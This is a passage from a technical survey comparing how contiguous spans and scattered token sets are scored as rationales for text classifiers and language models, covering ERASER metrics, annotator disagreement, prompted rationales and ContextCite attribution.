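ERASER's token-level and span-level scores for agreement with people can rank the same pair of rationales in opposite orders. Both are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's selection that is correct) and recall (the share of the human selection that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Token F1 counts matching tokens, while span-overlap F1 (IOU F1 in ERASER) counts matching contiguous spans. A span matches a human-marked span if the tokens they share make up more than half of all the tokens the two spans cover together.

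Suppose a person marks two pieces of the film review, "a superb cast" and "truly wonderful", for a total of five tokens. The model's token set is {superb, truly, wonderful}, and its span is "truly wonderful ending".

For token F1:

- All three tokens in the set are correct, and they cover three of the five human tokens. Precision is 1, recall is 0.60, and F1 is 0.75.
- Two of the span's three tokens are correct, and they cover two of the five. Precision is 0.67, recall is 0.40, and F1 is 0.50.

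For span-overlap F1:

- The token set has two pieces. "Superb" shares one token out of three with "a superb cast", which is too little. "Truly wonderful" matches exactly. One of two model pieces is correct and one of two human pieces is found, so F1 is 0.50.
- The span shares two tokens out of three with "truly wonderful", which is enough. Its only piece is correct and one of two human pieces is found, so precision is 1, recall is 0.50, and F1 is 0.67.

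Token F1 puts the token set first, by 0.75 to 0.50, and span-overlap F1 puts the span first, by 0.67 to 0.50.

The same thing happened with real models. When DeYoung and colleagues added human rationales when training Lei and colleagues' model on the Movies dataset, its token F1 fell from 0.322 to 0.285, but its span-overlap F1 rose from 0.012 to 0.124.

But span-overlap F1 doesn't always favour contiguous rationales. A single span can match at most one piece, so with 8.7 human-marked pieces in an average film review, its recall can't exceed about 0.11, or its F1 about 0.21. Long spans would score even lower. FRESH's spans on Movies have about 218 tokens, so they would almost never match an eight-token piece, even if they contained it. A fair comparison of the two types would report both scores and a random baseline for each type at the same length.

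### Whether human rationales are sufficient for models

Agreement scores treat the human rationale as the right answer. Carton and colleagues tested this assumption by running erasure tests on human rationales from six datasets with four kinds of classifier. They found that human rationales were not necessarily sufficient or comprehensive.

RoBERTa was the most accurate classifier, but on five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for it than for the much simpler logistic regression or random forests. A rationale that matched the human one perfectly could therefore fail to preserve the model's prediction.

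Some rationales fail because annotators leave out context that a model needs. In one FEVER example, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The Wikipedia text names the album in one sentence and gives the release date in the next, which refers to the album as "it". The annotators left the title out of the evidence, and its sufficiency was 0.005 on a scale where 1 is best. A person who has read the passage knows what "it" means, but a classifier that receives only the rationale doesn't have that information.

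Sufficiency also didn't indicate whether a classifier would still answer correctly from the rationales alone. Human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85 on MultiRC, almost the same on SST, and 0.77 on e-SNLI. When a RoBERTa model trained on full texts received only these rationales, its accuracy rose on MultiRC but fell on SST and e-SNLI.

Carton and colleagues use accuracy to rate the human rationales as strong for FEVER, MultiRC and Movies, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for SST and a set of Wikipedia comments with personal attacks. In the three strong datasets, people marked sentences or phrases of several words. Those datasets also have much longer texts, averaging over 300 words, compared with about 50 or fewer in the other three. Their rationales may therefore do better because there is more irrelevant text to remove, rather than because longer pieces work better for models.

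### When annotators disagree

Different people also mark different words. Researchers measure agreement between annotators with statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at chance level. In ERASER, kappa ranged from 0.62 for BoolQ and CoS-E to 0.85 for FEVER. For some datasets, including Movies and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks, which makes agreement look higher.

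Agreement between annotators depends on the procedure as well as the task. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports agreement (alpha) of 0.84 for a version of SST, 0.64 for judgements of grammar and 0.46 for HateXplain, a dataset of hate speech on social media. It attributes the differences to the tasks, since words such as "excellent" are easier to identify than the reasons a post is hateful. But HateXplain's annotators marked the words themselves, while for the other two datasets, two people checked rationales that a language model had written, so both started from the same suggestion.

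#### Merging several rationales into one

Before researchers can score a model, they usually merge the annotators' choices into one reference. The standard method is a majority vote on each token, and it can change the rationale's type. Suppose three people each mark one unbroken span in the film review:

- the first marks "a superb cast"
- the second marks "truly wonderful ending"
- the third marks the whole sentence

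The majority selects "a superb cast" and "truly wonderful ending". The reference has two pieces, although every annotator chose a single span, so no contiguous rationale could match it exactly.

*Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (2024) merges the annotators' rationales in HateXplain by majority vote because some annotators had marked many more words than others, and notes that the merged rationales were less cohesive as a result. A scattered reference rationale may therefore reflect the voting rule rather than how people explain their decisions.

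In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare this rule with alternatives. A union keeps every token that at least one annotator marked. A soft rationale gives each token a value between 0 and 1 based on how many annotators marked it. In the film review, the union would be the whole sentence. A simple average would give 0.67 to the six words that two annotators marked and 0.33 to the six words between them.

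One post in their study attacks people who support immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech and the third called it merely offensive. The third also marked "idiot", "culture" and "refugees", which the others had left out. The majority vote drops these three words, which distinguish the dissenting annotator's explanation, and keeps six words in four pieces. The union keeps nine words, also in four pieces, so the vote leaves shorter fragments.

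Muscato and colleagues then trained BERT-based classifiers to attend to the marked words, using majority-vote, union or soft rationales. They conclude that softer versions generally score better, but the results are mixed. With one training method, the best soft version raised token F1 on HateXplain from 0.651 to 0.681. On HateBRXplain, a Portuguese dataset whose annotators agreed more, it lowered token F1 from 0.745 to 0.655. The soft versions also used soft labels, and each result comes from a single random seed.

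A version trained on randomly sampled tokens had the highest span-overlap F1 on HateXplain (0.557), which is a good reason not to give much weight to small differences in this score.

Two annotators' rationales overlapped by 0.35 on average in one dataset and 0.67 in the other, where overlap is the number of tokens both marked divided by the number either marked. (The lower figure is presumably for HateXplain, but the sentence that reports the figures names HateBRXplain twice.) An overlap of 0.35 is below the 0.5 that ERASER requires for a matching piece, so many annotators would fail to match each other by a similar standard. A model's agreement score on such data is hard to interpret without the score one annotator would get against another.

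## Rationales that language models give when asked

A large language model can classify a text and then, if the user asks, point to its evidence. This takes one extra request and no token scores, so it works even when the user can't access the model's internals. But the model writes the rationale as a separate answer, so the rationale may be plausible without being faithful.

### How the prompt sets the type

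A BERT-style classifier can attach a zero or a one to each token it reads. A generative model can only write more text, so the prompt has to specify how that text refers to the input. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, group the formats in use into three families: tagging, indexing and matching. For the film review from earlier sections, the answers could look like this:

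| Format | What the model writes | Possible types |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging: a copy of the text with marks around the evidence | `a <e>superb</e> cast in a film that earns its <e>truly wonderful</e> ending` | span or token set |
| Indexing: the positions of the evidence | 2–2, 10–11 | span or token set |
| Matching: a list of words | superb, truly, wonderful | token set |
| Matching: a quotation | "truly wonderful ending" | span |

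When a model's answer is matched to the input text, the wording of the request determines whether the rationale is a span or a token set. "List the three most important words" is a request for a token set, and "quote the most important passage" is a request for a span. With "quote the relevant parts", the model can return several spans of any length.

The formats also differ in output length. If a 945-token news article contains three ten-token passages of evidence, tagging requires the model to reproduce all 945 tokens, while matching requires about 30 plus some formatting, and indexing requires only six numbers.

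### Errors in mapping the answer back to the text

An erasure test needs a mask, so a program has to locate the model's answer in the input. Semin and colleagues describe three common problems:

- The model alters the text as it copies. It may correct a typo, change a capital letter or even fix a factual error. One input contained "Saint - Gaudens" with spaces around the hyphen, and the model wrote "Saint-Gaudens", which an exact search would miss.
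- The model gives the wrong positions, because it can't count characters reliably. Some of the positions fall in the middle of a word or outside the text.
- The answer matches more than one place. In the sentence "good acting cannot save a script that is not good", a list containing "good" could refer to the praise or to the criticism.

They measured how these problems affect span labelling, where the model finds and classifies parts of a text. Two of their four tasks were finding names and finding a pattern that counts only in certain contexts, such as any word followed by "dry" unless "house" comes before it. The table gives F1 scores on overlapping characters, from 0 to 100, for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

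| Format | Names | Pattern in context |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 82.8 | 79.5 |
| Indexing | 27.7 | 36.6 |
| Indexing, with positions added to the input | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| Matching | 81.7 | 48.5 |
| Matching, with the number of the occurrence | 81.6 | 86.5 |

Asking which occurrence the model referred to raised the score for patterns by 38 points but made no difference for names, which are usually unambiguous. Tagging gave the most consistent results across models and tasks.

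Semin and colleagues also built LogitMatch, which prevents the model from altering the text it quotes. While the model writes a quotation, LogitMatch allows only tokens that continue a passage of the input, or a closing quotation mark, so every quotation is an exact contiguous span. This improved some results, but on names, Llama 3.3 scored 79.8 with LogitMatch and 81.7 without it. LogitMatch also can't establish that the quoted passage influenced the model's answer.

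Copying errors should affect spans more than single words. If a model copies each token correctly 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it copies a 30-token passage perfectly 74% of the time. Word lists are more likely to leave unclear which part of the text they refer to, because single words repeat more often than long passages do.

Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, asked models for the exact passages that support or contradict Czech and Slovak claims. Models often failed to copy the evidence word for word, which made their answers invalid. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, had a high share of correct outputs, while gpt-oss did poorly despite having 120 billion parameters.

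These errors can distort a faithfulness score. If a program skips words it can't find, it masks too little text, and the rationale looks less comprehensive than it is. Masking every copy of a repeated word may have the opposite effect.

### Prompted word lists and attribution

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, compared the words that language models listed when prompted against the words that attribution methods chose. They used e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios, a set of short biographies in which the task is to identify a medical occupation. The open models they tested were Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each text, they asked the model for as many words as human annotators had marked, and took the same number from each attribution method.

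They then masked the words and counted how often the predicted label changed. This flip rate is a version of comprehensiveness based on labels instead of probabilities.

Before any extra training, the test hardly worked on e-SNLI and FEVER. The models' accuracy on e-SNLI was 31% to 38%, close to chance for three labels, and they often chose the same label whatever the text. Masking every word changed fewer than 2% of Mistral's and Llama 2's predictions on either dataset, so a low flip rate could not show whether the selected words were the right ones.

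Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on each classification task and repeated the test. The table shows flip rates in percent, with attributions computed by multiplying gradients by the input.

| Dataset | Model | Prompted words | Attribution | Human rationale | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Mistral | 16.3 | 41.3 | 50.0 | 27.0 |
| e-SNLI | Llama 2 | 33.0 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 26.7 |
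| e-SNLI | Llama 3 | 22.3 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 28.3 |
| FEVER | Mistral | 7.3 | 11.7 | 18.7 | 5.0 |
| FEVER | Llama 2 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 7.0 |
| FEVER | Llama 3 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 8.7 |
| MedicalBios | Mistral | 8.9 | 16.8 | 14.2 | 2.7 |
| MedicalBios | Llama 2 | 14.2 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.3 |
| MedicalBios | Llama 3 | 16.1 | 18.8 | 22.3 | 0.9 |

Attribution has a higher flip rate than the prompted words in all nine cases. The gap is large on e-SNLI, but for Llama 3 on MedicalBios it is only about three biographies. Raw attention does worse than gradients, and in two cases its flip rate is below that of the prompted words.

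The experiment may have put prompting at a disadvantage in two ways. Models sometimes returned too few words or words that weren't in the text, so the test may have masked fewer words for prompted lists than for the other methods. This could explain why, on e-SNLI, the prompted lists of Mistral and Llama 3 had lower flip rates than random words. Fine-tuning on labels may also have made the models worse at answering requests for explanations. After fine-tuning, the F1 between Llama 3's lists and human rationales on e-SNLI fell from 43 to 30.

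Without fine-tuning, Llama 3 classified 83% of the biographies correctly, and the words it gave when prompted had a flip rate of 36.9%, compared with 28.8% for the best attribution method. For Mistral and Llama 2, attribution did better on the biographies even before fine-tuning. So attribution has a fairly consistent advantage for these models, but the Llama 3 result is an exception, and the test was working properly in that case.

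Fayyaz and colleagues tested the word lists from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo only for agreement with people, not for faithfulness. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest agreement of any model on all three datasets, with F1 scores of 53 on e-SNLI, 43 on FEVER and 61 on MedicalBios.

### Brandl and Eberle's comparison

Brandl and Eberle (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about prompting in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. They tested Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them on the tasks. For film reviews and news articles, the models explained only the labels they had predicted correctly.

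The film reviews were in English, Danish and Italian. The news articles came from a dataset about forced labour, and the models had to decide whether each article contained evidence of a given warning sign. The third task was to check claims about climate change against passages from Wikipedia. The table shows the agreement between the models' rationales and human ones, measured with Cohen's kappa.

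| Task | Average length in tokens | Kappa, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| English film reviews | 21 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| News: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21–0.48 |
| News: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27–0.41 |
| News: abusive working and living conditions | 945 | 0.19–0.27 |
| News: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Climate claims | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |

Kappa was lower for some of the translated reviews, at 0.31 for Mistral in Italian and about 0.33 for Mistral and Gemma 3 in Danish. The human annotators of the climate claims had a kappa of only 0.36 with each other, so a model could hardly have scored much higher on those claims.

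The difference between film reviews and news articles in this table can't be attributed to the type of rationale, so it isn't evidence that word lists are more plausible than passages. The prompt for film reviews asked for "individual words", while the prompt for news articles asked for "the parts of the text" that showed evidence, but the articles were also about 45 times as long and harder to classify. Among the news tasks, which all used the same prompt format, agreement was highest for overtime and violence, which have clear keywords such as "hours" and "sexual".

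#### The masking test

Brandl and Eberle masked each rationale step by step and recorded how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. An early, steep fall means the first tokens masked were important. They compared self-explanations with human rationales and with two attribution methods: gradients multiplied by the input, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP traces the output back through the network and divides it among the input tokens.

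Removing the tokens chosen by self-explanations produced the steepest fall in the model's preference for the correct answer, especially over the first 5% to 10% of tokens. Self-explanations did at least as well as human rationales. On some news articles, the preference partly recovered as more tokens were removed, possibly because the remaining evidence then had a different meaning.

The order of masking accounts for part of this result. A prompted rationale doesn't rank its tokens, so Brandl and Eberle ranked them by repeatedly finding the one token, or the three tokens in longer texts, whose removal had the largest effect. They ranked human rationales the same way but masked attribution tokens in order of their scores. The search uses the same quantity the test measures, much like the per-text selection that raised comprehensiveness for BERT-family classifiers.

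Masking the self-explanations in random order produced a smaller fall. The result shows that a prompted rationale contains some tokens with a strong effect on the answer, but it doesn't show that the model can identify them. A fairer comparison would take the same number of tokens from an attribution method and rank them with the same search.

LRP also gave high scores to tokens with little meaning, including the marker at the start of the model's input, publishers' names and fragments of web addresses. Brandl and Eberle see this as a different explanation strategy. These tokens may matter to the computation, but they do little to help a reader understand why the article counts as evidence of forced labour. Limiting the attribution to the words of the article would have removed the formatting markers, but not the publishers' names.

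#### Why the two studies disagree

Fayyaz and colleagues masked the whole list at once, so the order of the words made no difference, and they included misclassified texts. They also fine-tuned their models, while Brandl and Eberle prompted models as users normally would. Any of these differences could reverse the result, so it is too early to say whether attribution or prompting is generally more faithful. Gradients multiplied by the input did well in one study and poorly in the other, which suggests that the choice of test matters a great deal.

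### From words to sentences in long inputs

A language model may answer a question from a whole report or a set of search results. Methods that explain the answer by removing text and rerunning the model then need many runs to work word by word. A 945-token article has about 32 sentences, so removing each token in turn takes 945 runs, while removing each sentence in turn takes about 32.

Removing a single word also tends to have a weaker effect than removing a sentence, because the model can often guess the word from its neighbours or find the same information elsewhere. A word can also be unclear without its sentence. One report of an American football game described both the first and the third quarter as "scoreless". When a model answered a question about the third quarter, an attribution method gave its two highest scores to the two copies of "scoreless". A list containing only that word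 would not show which quarter it described.

### Removing sentences to attribute an answer

The football example comes from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, who developed a method for finding the parts of a context that led a model to make a statement. ContextCite usually works with sentences:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make a set of shortened contexts, typically 32, by dropping each sentence with a probability of one half.
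3. For each shortened context, calculate how likely the model is to write the original statement, and convert this probability p to log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present. The fitting method, LASSO, sets the weights of most sentences to zero.
5. Use the remaining weights as the sentences' scores.

The method resembles LIME, applied to generated text. It needs few runs because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In theory, the number of runs grows with the number of relevant parts times the logarithm of the total number of parts. If an answer depends on 3 of 98 sentences, or on 30 of 2,000 words, using words would take about 17 times as many runs as using sentences.

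Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries, mainly with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 mini. They removed the highest-scored sentences and measured how much less likely the original statement became. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradients, similarity of meaning, and removing one sentence at a time. A smaller test with Llama 3 70B gave similar results. ContextCite also matched or beat the alternatives when it scored single words, but these scores less accurately predicted the effect of removing random parts of the text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that words depend on each other more than sentences do, which makes a linear model less accurate.

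In effect, ContextCite applies the top-k rule to sentences. Each selected sentence is readable, but the selected sentences can still be scattered through the text.

#### Repeated information

Repeated evidence causes problems here too. Suppose two sentences give the same date, and the log-odds of the answer are 4 if either is present and −4 if both are missing. Removing one sentence at a time would give both a score of zero. A linear model fitted to all four combinations gives each sentence a weight of 4, so both count as evidence, but it wrongly predicts that removing just one would lower the log-odds.

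With five such sentences, each weight falls to 0.5, and all five are missing in only about one in 32 runs. LASSO could easily reduce their weights to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend checking the linear model's predictions on a few extra shortened contexts.

ContextCite can also miss evidence that supports a statement indirectly, through an earlier sentence in the answer. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the birth date from the context may have little effect on the second sentence.

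#### Causes and support

A quotation that a model gives on request usually supports its answer. ContextCite removes sentences from the context to identify which ones caused the answer, whether or not they support it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, a search for quotations that actually support the claim may find nothing, but ContextCite should find the misread sentence.

In one case, Phi-3 mini refused to summarise a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York, into which researchers had inserted a string designed to cause a refusal. ContextCite instead gave its highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused to summarise the article without the inserted string, which suggests that ContextCite was right.

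ContextCite needs 32 extra runs of the model, although these can happen in parallel and can also be used to attribute every other statement in the answer. It also needs the probability of the statement, which a user who sees only the model's text doesn't have.

### Which findings carry over from small classifiers

None of these studies prompted one model for both a contiguous span and a token set on the same texts, so they can't show which type is more faithful or easier to understand when a language model selects the rationale. Even recent work on sufficiency, such as the 2025 study by Kamp and colleagues, often uses small models.

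| Finding from small classifiers | Evidence from larger language models |
|---|---|
| Spans were often more sufficient, and token sets more comprehensive | No comparison in these studies |
| People found spans easier to read | No comparison for prompted rationales |
| Some rationales score no better than random ones | Confirmed for some prompted word lists, but no comparison of quotations with random passages |
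| A rationale can leave out the words that determined the selection | Confirmed for Llama 3 on template film reviews |
| Linked span pairs can improve explanations | Some support from models with 9 to 14 billion parameters, but no comparison with token sets |

The models in these tests are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may follow instructions and copy text more accurately. That would reduce mapping errors but wouldn't necessarily make their rationales more faithful.

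Comparing spans with scattered token sets would take only two more requests per text, one for a quotation of k words and one for a list of k words. Since models often return the wrong number of words, researchers would have to check each answer and compare only pairs of equal length. They would also need to record which occurrence of each word the answer refers to, and to mask random spans and random token sets of the same length for use as baselines.
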